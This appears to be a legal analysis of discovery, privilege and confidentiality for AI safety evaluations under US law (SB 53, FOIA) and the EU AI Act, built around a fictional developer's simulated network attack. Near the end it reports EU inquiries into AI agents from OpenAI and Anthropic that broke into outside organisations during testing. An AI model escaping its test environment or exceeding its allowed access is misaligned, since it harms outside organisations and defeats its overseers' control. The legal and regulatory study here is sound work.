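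The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania rejected claims of work-product protection and attorney-client privilege over a consultant's report in *In re Rutter's Data Security Breach Litigation* (2021). Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores, had its lawyers hire the consultancy Kroll the day after it received security alerts in May 2019. Kroll gave its report to Rutter's, with no sign that the lawyers received it first. The court rejected the work-product claim based on Kroll's contract and the testimony of the executive who signed it. The contract said that the purpose was to determine whether anyone had compromised sensitive data, and the executive testified that he had not been contemplating lawsuits and that Kroll would have done the work anyway.

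Companies sometimes succeed in protecting data breach investigation reports from disclosure. Target protected a report prepared for its lawyers because it had also run a real, separate investigation and disclosed those results. Experian, which also succeeded, had kept its full report from the team responding to its breach. But McGuireWoods' *Another Company Loses a Data Breach Investigation Work Product Claim* notes that only a handful of companies have succeeded.

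The Ninth Circuit has been more willing to protect documents with two purposes. In *In re Grand Jury Subpoena (Torf)* (2004), it protected the files of an environmental consultant whom a company's lawyer had hired because of a federal investigation, even though the company also needed the consultant's work to satisfy regulators. The court found that the legal purpose was part of all the work. A developer in a federal court in California would surely cite this case.

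### Routine tests, lawyers' tests and incident reviews

Larkfield's pre-release evaluation has almost no claim to work-product protection. Larkfield tests every model before release, and it had no particular lawsuit in mind when it tested this one. It might also need the results for its SB 53 transparency report. Routing every test through the legal department would not help, because a company can't protect ordinary business records by putting a lawyer in charge of them. A lawyer's separate memo on whether the results create legal risks should still be privileged.

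An evaluation ordered by counsel has a better chance of being protected from disclosure. Suppose a hacker has used Larkfield's model to attack a business, and Larkfield's outside lawyers hire a testing firm to find out whether the hacker could have succeeded without the model. The firm reports only to the lawyers, while Larkfield's engineers separately investigate and fix the safeguards. The firm's report would probably be work product, especially if the business could hire its own expert to run a similar test. The protection would be much weaker if Larkfield used the report to decide how to change its product. It would largely disappear if Larkfield called the firm's expert at trial and the expert had relied on the report.

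Privilege is hardest to predict for an incident review. Larkfield may well expect to be sued after a break-in, but it also has to stop the attack, repair its safeguards and decide whether to notify California under SB 53. A single report serving all these purposes would resemble Clark Hill's. Larkfield could commission one factual report for its engineers and another for its lawyers, but it would have to pay for both and would probably have to disclose the first. Including the original server logs in either report would not make them privileged.

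### Self-critical analysis

Some companies have asked courts to recognise a privilege for self-critical analysis, an organisation's candid review of its own performance. The privilege would apply even if no lawyer was involved and no lawsuit was expected. The idea comes from *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a malpractice case about a patient's death. The plaintiff wanted the minutes of meetings where hospital staff had reviewed the patient's treatment. A federal judge in Washington, D.C. denied the request, reasoning that better care depended on frank criticism and that doctors would not criticise each other frankly if a plaintiff could later quote them.

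The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990). The university had denied tenure to Rosalie Tung, who complained of discrimination, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission subpoenaed the confidential reviews of her work and that of several male colleagues. The university argued that reviewers would be less honest if their reviews could be disclosed. The justices unanimously refused to create a privilege, because Congress had applied discrimination law to universities without including one. They also doubted that disclosure would do as much harm as the university claimed. The case concerned academic peer review, but it made courts more reluctant to recognise similar new privileges.

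The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992) is closer to Larkfield's position. An injured seaman wanted the minutes of his ship's safety committee from before the accident. The court held that the privilege, if it existed, did not cover routine safety reviews. Companies already have good reason to conduct them, since preventing accidents prevents lawsuits, and they rarely expect the reviews to stay secret. For the same reasons, the privilege would not cover a routine pre-release evaluation.

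Supporters of the privilege argue that a company creates evidence against itself when it looks hard for dangers, and can avoid this by not looking. Opponents answer that the injured person usually can't get the information anywhere else, and that secrecy would help companies that knew about a danger and ignored it. *Dowling* seems right for a shipowner, who normally has to pay for injuries on board. It is less convincing for AI, because a developer may doubt that anyone could make it pay for an attack by one of its users.

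Courts are unlikely to protect internal safety evaluations under a privilege for self-critical analysis. In *FTC v. TRW* (1980), the D.C. Circuit observed that courts had consistently refused to apply that privilege against government agencies. California courts can't create one because section 911 of the state's Evidence Code leaves new privileges to legislation. A state appeals court rejected the privilege on that ground in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996).

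### The privilege Congress created for patient safety

For health care, Congress largely accepted the argument in *Bredice*. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 encourages hospitals and other providers to send reports on medical errors to patient safety organisations, which analyse them and recommend improvements. A report that a provider prepares for one of these organisations and sends to it becomes "patient safety work product". With a few exceptions, the Act bars its use as evidence in federal or state proceedings and also shields it from subpoenas, discovery and public-records requests.

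The privilege does not cover a patient's medical record or information that the provider keeps separately. An injured patient can therefore find out what treatment she received, but may not see the hospital's analysis of what went wrong.

Hospitals and patients have fought over whether privilege covers records that state law also requires. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the Kentucky Supreme Court held that a hospital could not use the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act to withhold an incident report that state regulations required it to create. Florida's Supreme Court took a similar view in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), which concerned a state constitutional right to see records of medical mistakes. Hospitals argued that such rulings would destroy the candour Congress wanted to protect. Kentucky's court softened its position in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*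 (2016), letting a provider keep its reports privileged if it meets the state's requirements in some other way. In *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit held that a document can be privileged even if the provider did not create it solely for a patient safety organisation.

A similar law for AI would have the same problem. If Larkfield sent its evaluation to a national safety organisation under a federal privilege, California would still require it to publish a summary of the same test. Congress would have to specify whether the privilege covered only the extra analysis or also the test results behind the summary. The Kentucky compromise would work reasonably well, because the developer could keep its analysis private only after giving the state everything the state required.

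### Giving a privileged document to a regulator

A company normally waives attorney-client privilege when it voluntarily shows a privileged communication to an outsider, including a regulator. In *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978), the Eighth Circuit allowed selective waiver, which lets a company give a document to an agency and still withhold it from private plaintiffs. Most other federal appeals courts that have considered selective waiver have rejected it. In *Westinghouse v. Republic of the Philippines* (1991), the Third Circuit held that the company lost both attorney-client privilege and work-product protection by showing the SEC and the Justice Department its lawyers' findings about alleged bribery. The Ninth Circuit also rejected selective waiver in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012).

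Companies lose work-product protection less easily than attorney-client privilege, usually only by disclosing the document to an adversary or making it likely that an adversary will see it. Sharing a report with a friendly outside tester might not waive the protection, but an agency investigating the company is usually an adversary. Capital One had given its report to regulators and Clark Hill had given its report to the FBI, but neither company's court had to decide whether this was a waiver.

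Under section 912 of the California Evidence Code, a disclosure waives attorney-client privilege only if nobody coerced the holder into making it, but failing to claim the privilege when there is a chance to do so can also waive it. If the attorney general subpoenas a lawyer's memo, Larkfield should therefore object, because sending the memo in could waive the privilege even if it is marked "confidential."

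A legislature can let developers give privileged material to a regulator without waiving the privilege against others. Federal law does this for banks, and Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, included a similar clause for documents that developers give to the attorney general. SB 53 creates less difficulty for developers than a broad subpoena might, because it requires summaries and incident reports, which developers can write without revealing legal advice.

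Publishing test results doesn't waive privilege over the legal advice about them. In *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (D.C. Superior Court, 2025), the District argued that Meta had waived privilege when an executive publicly denied that the company buried unfavourable research. Judge Yvonne Williams disagreed because the executive had not revealed any specific communication with a lawyer, though she ordered Meta to produce the documents for a different reason.

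### The crime-fraud exception and Meta's research

Privilege does not protect a client who consults a lawyer for help in committing a crime or fraud. In its consumer-protection suit against Meta, the District of Columbia invoked this exception for four documents from 2022 and 2023 in which Meta researchers discussed advice from the company's lawyers.

According to the order, two of the documents relayed advice to remove parts of research showing that Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use them. A third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth was about a presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Meta was already facing related lawsuits when the lawyers gave this advice.

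Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed legal advice in order to obscure its liability. She did not find that it had committed a crime or fraud, and her order does not name one. She relied instead on earlier decisions extending the crime-fraud exception to other misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

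The ruling is easiest to defend where it covers advice to remove findings that investigators might want. It is more doubtful where it covers advice against starting a study, since companies usually have no duty to create evidence for their opponents. LCJ, which campaigns on civil litigation rules, argues in *In re Meta Platforms, Inc and Instagram, LLC v. District of Columbia* that the crime-fraud exception applies only if the client hired the lawyer to further a crime or fraud and the advice advanced it.

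Williams refused to reconsider, and on 16 July 2026 the D.C. Court of Appeals declined to intervene. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had sided with Meta, says the appeals court found no "clear and indisputable" error. That is a demanding standard for emergency review, so the court did not endorse Williams's reasoning.

Federal judges in California have been less receptive. One held in January 2026 that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about its research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In June, a magistrate judge rejected a similar attempt by state attorneys general to overcome Meta's privilege claims, but ordered the company to produce more versions of a disputed slide deck (Daily Journal, 2026, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*). In an earlier copyright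 suit over Meta's AI training, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) refused to apply the exception to a document written after the alleged crime was complete.

California's version of the exception, section 956 of its Evidence Code, covers crime and fraud but does not mention other misconduct. Larkfield's lawyer could safely tell engineers to stop calling a test result "catastrophic" if the word was inaccurate. If, after the business had sued, she told them to delete the three successful attacks from the report, she would risk losing the privilege and facing a charge of destroying evidence.

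### A possible privilege for AI evaluations

Jeff Kosseff's *The Cybersecurity Privilege* (2016) proposed a stand-alone privilege for companies' work on preventing and investigating cyberattacks, even when that work isn't done through lawyers. Such a privilege might cover a developer's review of a break-in by its own AI agents, but probably not a test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

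The federal privilege for lenders' self-tests would be a better model for evaluations. Since 1996, a lender that voluntarily tests itself for discrimination, for example by sending people who pose as borrowers, has been able to keep the results privileged. If the test shows that a violation probably occurred, the lender must take appropriate corrective action to keep the privilege. The privilege does not cover tests that the law requires, and the lender loses it by using the results in its own defence.

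A version of this privilege for AI could protect optional tests, which are the easiest for a nervous company to skip. Larkfield could try an unusual attack on its own model without having to give the transcript to a future plaintiff, provided it addressed any problems it found. That condition would partly answer the objection about companies that discover a danger and ignore it.

A privilege that depends on corrective action would be hard to apply to AI developers. A lender can compare its conduct with discrimination law, but a developer that finds a dangerous capability may not have broken any law. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.3-Codex with six known jailbreaks and said it would fix them. A court would have to decide whether that was adequate corrective action, and the parties would need much of the privileged material to argue about it.

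The privilege could also undermine negligence law. A plaintiff often has to prove what the developer knew before release, and internal tests may be the only good evidence. SB 53 would not replace that evidence, because it requires developers to disclose only summaries. A developer might also call its most revealing tests "optional" and leave them out of the framework that determines what it must disclose.

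## Confidentiality after information reaches the state

A developer cannot withhold a document from the state just because its contents are secret. If California's attorney general subpoenaed the fictional Larkfield's report on its simulated network attack, Larkfield would have to hand over the whole report, including its trade secrets. Confidentiality rules would then limit who else could read the report and, in a few cases, what the government could do with it. Section 11183 of California's Government Code, for instance, makes it a crime for an investigator to reveal a company's private business information from subpoenaed records, except in court and a few other settings.

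### Redactions in published documents

SB 53 lets a developer black out parts of the documents it has to publish, such as its framework and transparency reports. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) allows a redaction only if it is necessary for one of five purposes:

- protecting the developer's trade secrets
- protecting the developer's cybersecurity
- protecting public safety
- protecting the national security of the United States
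- complying with federal or state law

Avoiding embarrassment is not on the list, and neither is protecting ordinary business information that falls short of a trade secret.

The developer must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. Suppose Larkfield's transparency report explains how the model got past a login system through a flaw the software's maker has not fixed. Larkfield could replace the passage with a note that it removed details of an unfixed flaw because attackers could use them. A note that said only "removed for security reasons" would probably be inadequate, since Larkfield could safely say more.

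The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years but does not have to send it to the state, and the Act assigns no office to review redactions. The attorney general could subpoena the full version and seek a penalty if Larkfield had no proper ground for the redaction, but would first need some reason to investigate.

A developer can avoid these duties by writing less. SB 53 requires summaries, so Larkfield could leave the login flaw out of its report and would then have nothing to redact, explain or keep. The main limit on such omissions is the Act's ban on misleading statements.

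New York and Illinois copied the redaction rule almost word for word. In Illinois, the yearly auditor can read the unredacted documents, but the developer can bind the auditor to secrecy. As published by the Illinois General Assembly, the law gives the attorney general only a redacted copy of the audit report, even on request. The auditor may therefore know more about a developer's compliance than the attorney general, who enforces the law, unless the attorney general uses a subpoena.

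### Exemptions from public-records laws

Public-records laws let anyone ask an agency for its documents without giving a reason. SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and whistleblower reports from disclosure under these laws. The exemption covers each report as a whole, so the state can withhold harmless pages too. California's constitution requires the legislature to justify such a limit, and the legislature found that the reports could contain information that would threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The bill originally would have made assessments of internal use public, but an analysis for the California Legislature lists a switch to confidential summaries among the amendments.

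Officials can still send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies, but they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict internal-use summaries more tightly, limiting access to staff with a specific need to know.

SB 53 does not stop the attorney general from using an incident report as evidence against the company that filed it. A protective order could restrict disclosure of the report during discovery, but California courts presume that court records are open to the public, so the company might have to persuade a judge to seal the report once it became evidence.

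New York's law allows more sharing, because its office can also pass on internal-use summaries and must consider sending both kinds of report to the attorney general. The shared copies stay exempt from public-records requests. The New York State Senate's text of the law appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts internal-use assessments made under section 1421, but the duty to send summaries of them is in section 1422. A newspaper could argue that the exemption does not cover those summaries. A court would probably apply the exemption anyway. But New York judges read such exemptions narrowly, so the legislature would be wise to fix the error.

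Illinois exempts the same reports as California, and adds unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers that end up in the state's hands. (The European Union's AI Act imposes its own duty of confidentiality on regulators, in Article 78.)

### Trade secrets in federal files

If California sends an incident report to a federal agency, the state exemption does not bind that agency. The federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) applies instead. Its Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and "commercial or financial information" that the government obtained from someone and that is "privileged or confidential".

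For decades most courts followed *National Parks v. Morton* (1974). Under its test, information that a company had to submit was confidential only if releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in the future. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store in the country received in food stamps. A trial judge found that publication might increase competition between grocers but would not substantially harm them, and ordered the department to release the figures.

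The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. It held that information is confidential at least where the owner "customarily and actually" keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether information could lose its protection if the government had given no such assurance.

If a federal agency with the power to do so requires Larkfield to submit its evaluation report and promises to keep it secret, Larkfield can now claim confidentiality mostly on the basis of its own habit of keeping such reports private. Under the old test, the report would have been confidential only if publication would probably cause one of those harms. The D.C. Circuit had already used a similar test, based on the company's habits, for information given voluntarily since *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* in 1992. The new test favours secretive companies,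 because a developer that never publishes its success rates has a better claim to confidentiality than one that usually does.

The report would also have to count as commercial. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1983), the D.C. Circuit held that manufacturers' safety data on artificial eye lenses were commercial because the companies needed the data to get their products approved. A developer's test results for its own model look similar, at least where the developer uses them to decide whether to release it.

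Journalists can still argue for disclosure. Larkfield could not claim confidentiality for a score it had already published in a system card, and the agency must release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Since 2016, to withhold information, an agency must also reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. Courts disagree about how this requirement applies to Exemption 4 after *Argus Leader*. If the harm has to be commercial, something like the old test has partly returned.

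FOIA exemptions permit an agency to withhold a document but don't require it to, as the Supreme Court explained in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). But the federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to release trade secrets without legal authority, and a company can sue to stop a release that would break that law. It may also have a takings claim if the agency publishes. Section 21(f) of the FTC Act is stricter. It exempts from FOIA whatever a company hands over under compulsion in a law-enforcement investigation, so reporters can't use a FOIA request to get the files the FTC is now collecting from OpenAI and Anthropic.

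### Laws that also restrict use

Two federal laws go further and stop the government from using certain information against the company that supplied it. Both aim to encourage companies to share information about security threats.

Under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, a company can voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security information about the security of systems such as power grids and ask for protection. The information is then exempt from FOIA. If the company submitted it in good faith, federal, state and local authorities and private plaintiffs may not use it directly in a civil case without the company's written consent. Prosecutors can still use it in criminal cases.

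This protection would help Larkfield if its model found a flaw in software that runs power stations. It would probably not help with a general test on a simulated corporate network, because the results would reveal little about any particular infrastructure. The protection also does not cover information that the government or a plaintiff obtains independently, so Larkfield could not shield its test transcripts from California by sending copies to the federal government.

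The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers defensive measures and "cyber threat indicators", which include security flaws and methods of defeating security controls. If a company shares indicators under the Act, federal, state and local governments may not use them to regulate its lawful activities, including through enforcement. However, a state could argue that a company's breach of SB 53 was never a "lawful" activity. The Act also protects companies from being sued for sharing. Larkfield's description of how its model defeated a login system could qualify as an indicator, but the model's success rate and the engineer's memo about identity checks would not.

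The 2015 Act was in force in late November 2026 but close to expiring. It was originally due to expire on 30 September 2025. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, Congress has since extended it to 11 December 2026, and a defence bill that the House has passed would extend it through 2035. The Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports two gaps in coverage. Information that companies share before the Act expires stays protected, but a lawyer advising Larkfield in December would have to check that the Act was still in force before approving a new submission.

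### Details that would help an attacker

Some evaluation details, such as a set of prompts that defeats Larkfield's safeguards, are dangerous to publish even though no competitor would pay for them. But the software Larkfield built to run its tests may be valuable to a rival and useless to a criminal.

The difference affects who can agree to publication and how long secrecy should last. Larkfield can give up its own trade secret, but it should not be able to consent to publication on behalf of the people an attack would hurt. A trade secret may be worth keeping for decades, whereas details of a software flaw lose most of their danger once users have installed a fix. Instructions for making a weapon may stay dangerous indefinitely.

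SB 53 lists cybersecurity and public safety alongside trade secrets, which makes danger a separate ground for confidentiality. FOIA has no general exemption for dangerous information. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a Washington State resident requested maps showing how far an explosion at a nearby naval base would reach. The Navy feared the maps would help an attacker and withheld them under an exemption for internal personnel rules. The Supreme Court held that the exemption did not apply, but suggested that the government might classify such information, use an exemption for law-enforcement records or ask Congress for a new one. A federal agency holding dangerous details from an AI evaluation would face the same problem, although Exemption 4 would often cover those details if the developer had kept them private.

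A developer can easily claim that disclosing part of a report would be dangerous, and outsiders will struggle to check. A regulator with the full document could ask the developer to identify the passage and the step of an attack that it would make easier, then look for the same information in published research. If they still disagreed, the regulator could give the redacted report to one group of security experts and the full report to another, and compare how far each group got in attacking an isolated copy of the system. That would be too expensive for routine use, but a few such tests might discourage developers from exaggerating. The regulator should also set a date to reconsider the redaction, such as 90 days after the flaw is fixed.

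California's Office of Emergency Services doesn't receive unredacted transparency reports, so it could not do any of this on its own. New York's office might be able to require unredacted reports under its power to set additional reporting rules.

### What the public needs to see

People outside a company need enough information to check its safety claims, but they can check most claims without the whole record. The table sorts the parts of Larkfield's evaluation by the harm that publishing them could do.

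| Part of the evaluation | Value to a competitor | Help to an attacker | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three successes in ten runs, with the safeguards active at the time | Low | Low | The public |
| Software for running the tests | High | Low | Regulators and auditors |
| Commands that exploit an unfixed flaw | Low | High until the flaw is fixed | Regulators and the software's maker |
| Prompts that defeat the safeguards | Low | High until the developer blocks them | Regulators and trusted testers |

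Trade secrecy is a poor reason to hide the first row. A rival would learn almost nothing about building a model from the success rate, but a customer or a neighbour's hospital could learn that "below threshold" meant three successful attacks. Larkfield might answer that criminals could use a high score to choose which model to misuse. That objection has some merit, but developers already advertise how well their models code and find security flaws.

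Of the grounds for confidentiality, national security is the hardest for the public to assess, and SB 53 lets a developer invoke it without asking any government agency. A developer that relies on it should at least have to show that a federal official shares the concern.

Keeping incident reports secret makes sense while a company is still containing an attack, and promising secrecy may make companies more willing to report. But the SB 53 exemption has no end date. The state's yearly summary will leave out names, and because there are so few large developers, it may have to leave out many other details to keep them anonymous. Publishing most of each report after a year or two would let outsiders learn from an incident without interfering with the response. Plaintiffs could then read the reports too, which developers would object to, but a plaintiff who sues can already get the company's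 copy in discovery.

### Outside evaluators and employees

Developers usually make outside evaluators sign nondisclosure agreements, partly because evaluators may see unreleased models or versions without safeguards. Some agreements also let the developer review a report before publication. These agreements are contracts and create no privilege, so an evaluator must still answer a valid subpoena.

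The firm is in a harder position if it wants to volunteer information. Suppose it watches Larkfield's model complete the attack, and Larkfield then announces that the model failed every run. SB 53's whistleblower rules protect only the developer's own employees who are responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors, but legislators removed that protection. Anyone may report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but a false announcement does not count as one.

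If the firm told the attorney general anyway, Larkfield might sue it for breach of contract. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce agreements that keep people from talking to the authorities. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), the First Circuit stopped a drug company from using settlement agreements to keep employees from speaking to the federal agency that investigates discrimination. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also protects individuals from trade-secret claims if they tell officials in confidence about a suspected violation of law, though it does not mention claims for breach of contract. A firm would be safer if its agreement had a clause allowing such reports, and Illinois legislators could usefully have required that clause for auditors.

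Larkfield's own safety engineer has much better protection. SB 53 forbids retaliation and bans any contract or policy that would stop her from making a protected report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If Larkfield fired her and she proved that her report contributed to the decision, Larkfield would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. A court could order Larkfield to stop retaliating while the case continued, and an appeal would not suspend that order. These rules do not protect her if she goes to a journalist.

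Illinois has similar protections, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so New York workers have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law. Because that section covers many independent contractors, a freelance tester Larkfield hired could be better protected in New York than in California.

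## The European Union's rules

Parties to a lawsuit in most EU countries have less power to demand documents than Rule 26 gives them in the United States, and the EU relies more on its regulator. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to record their safety evaluations in detail and share them with the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Injured people have a narrower route under a new directive on defective products, which lets a judge order a company to disclose evidence and presume that its product was defective if the company refuses.

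### What developers owe the AI Office

The strictest duties cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. The European Commission can also add other models. According to a question-and-answer page from the Commission, the rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market. The company's revenue and location don't matter. The rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

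Article 53 makes developers keep technical documentation, including the results of their evaluations, and hand it over when the AI Office asks. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document the tests
- assess and reduce systemic risks that come from the model's development, release or use
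- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its infrastructure from attack

The duty to reduce risk goes beyond disclosure. A developer that reported an alarming result and then did nothing would probably breach Article 55, even if it had complied with SB 53.

Most large developers use the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's safety and security chapter as the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test their models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code. X signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, so it must show compliance another way.

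#### The model report

A company that signed the chapter must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it releases a model. If it is acting in good faith, it can send an interim version and finish the full report within 15 business days. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk and explain how the company ran and scored each test and how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities. It must also justify the decision to release the model and identify conditions that would undermine that justification.

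The Code requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any transcripts that materially affected the company's understanding of the risk. For its simulated network attack, the fictional Larkfield would have to send the score and at least five of the ten transcripts, whereas a "below threshold" line would probably be enough in California. Five random transcripts would have about a 92% chance of including at least one of the three successful attacks, but Larkfield would probably have to send all three anyway because they affected its view of the risk.

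The AI Office gets this report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public may see very little, because companies have to publish a summary only if it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. The EU regulator therefore gets much more information than California's does, but the public may get less than it would under SB 53.

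The Code also covers more cyber tests than SB 53. One of its listed risks is that a model will help people carry out large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, so it covers tests of how much a model speeds up a skilled human hacker. The Code also sets shorter deadlines for reporting incidents than SB 53 does. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

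### Information requests and fines

According to the Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and move to compulsory powers if these are not enough.

The main compulsory power is the information request. Under the text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Its request must state:

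- the legal basis and the purpose
- what information it wants
- the deadline
- the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers

The Commission can ask for information simply to find out whether a developer is complying. It does not have to suspect an infringement, much as the FTC did not in *Morton Salt*.

EU competition law is a little stricter about requests for information. In *HeidelbergCement v. Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled a decision requiring a cement maker to answer a long questionnaire, because the Commission had described the suspected infringement too vaguely. A developer could cite this case against an unclear request. But Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request information simply to check compliance, so it could probably satisfy the Court by naming the model and the duty it was checking.

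Larkfield might have room to object to a request for the engineer's memo about identity checks. Neither article requires the memo, so the Commission would have to explain why it needed it. The Commission could say that the memo would help show whether Larkfield had taken reasonable steps to reduce a systemic risk, which seems a good enough reason.

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €2 billion in turnover could owe up to €60 million, whereas California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a company for breaking the Act's main duties, ignoring an information request or giving a misleading answer. Larkfield could therefore owe a fine for misreporting a test even if its model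 and safeguards met every requirement.

Before fining Larkfield, the European Commission would have to send it preliminary findings and let it respond. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives companies at least 21 days and 50 pages to respond. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

### When the Commission runs its own tests

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, a power that no US state law on frontier AI gives a regulator. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation if the answers to the office's information requests are insufficient to assess compliance, or if the office wants to investigate systemic risks, for instance after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel of independent experts. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

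The implementing regulation lets the Commission ask for source code, model weights, the servers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. If it appoints outside experts, it must check whether they have had contracts with the developer or its competitors, going back at least 12 months.

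With that access, the Commission could repeat Larkfield's simulated attack 200 times to get a much more reliable success rate than ten runs would give. It could also test the model without safeguards. But doing this well takes skilled people. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the AI Office employs only about 125 staff, and that the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of US export-control orders. The Commission's power to demand access is of limited use if another government can forbid the company to give it.

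### The first requests

The Commission sent its first binding requests in late August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, which cannot be right if Borak's report is accurate.

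Some requests covered safety, including security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. Others covered copyright and training data. Mondaq puts more than 30 companies in the copyright group. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, put the number at about 20, with about 10 more in the safety group. Her figures fit the overall total better.

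On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had broken into outside organisations. Citing the Euronews report, Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) said that both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen confirmed that the two companies were among the recipients.

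The Commission had not opened formal proceedings against Anthropic or OpenAI when Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* appeared in December. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the Commission planned to do so that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can use its investigative powers without opening formal proceedings, so the earlier reports of an "investigation" were not necessarily wrong.

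#### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic have a potentially strong defence because the break-ins happened during tests, and Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Four members of the European Parliament have complained that the Act leaves people unprotected at that stage.

The Commission disagrees. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but start to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. This policy is sensible, but it has little basis in the text of Article 2(8). The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory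 or simulation. A model that escapes by accident is not being tested for its intended purpose, so this exclusion does not seem to cover it.

The Commission has better arguments. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its release, which would mean little if the Act ignored everything a company did before release. The exemption is also harder to apply if the company had already released the model it was testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested another approach, treating the break-ins as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If that research involved only unreleased models, the Commission would still have to overcome the exemption.

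The location of the harm may matter too, since the Commission asked whether the break-ins had affected any organisations based in the EU. A company that thinks the Act does not apply could ask the EU's General Court to annul a binding request, but it would probably have to supply the information before the court ruled, because filing the case would not normally suspend the duty to answer.

### Confidentiality

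Article 78 requires the Commission and anyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and national security. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary and must delete it once they no longer need it. The independent experts have the same duty of confidentiality.

The Commission can still use a document against the company that supplied it. The implementing regulation allows the Commission to disclose information that it needs to prove an infringement. If it accuses several developers, one developer's outside lawyers and technical experts may see another's documents under strict terms, but the developers' employees may not. A company must identify its business secrets if the Commission asks, and the Commission can treat anything the company fails to identify as non-confidential.

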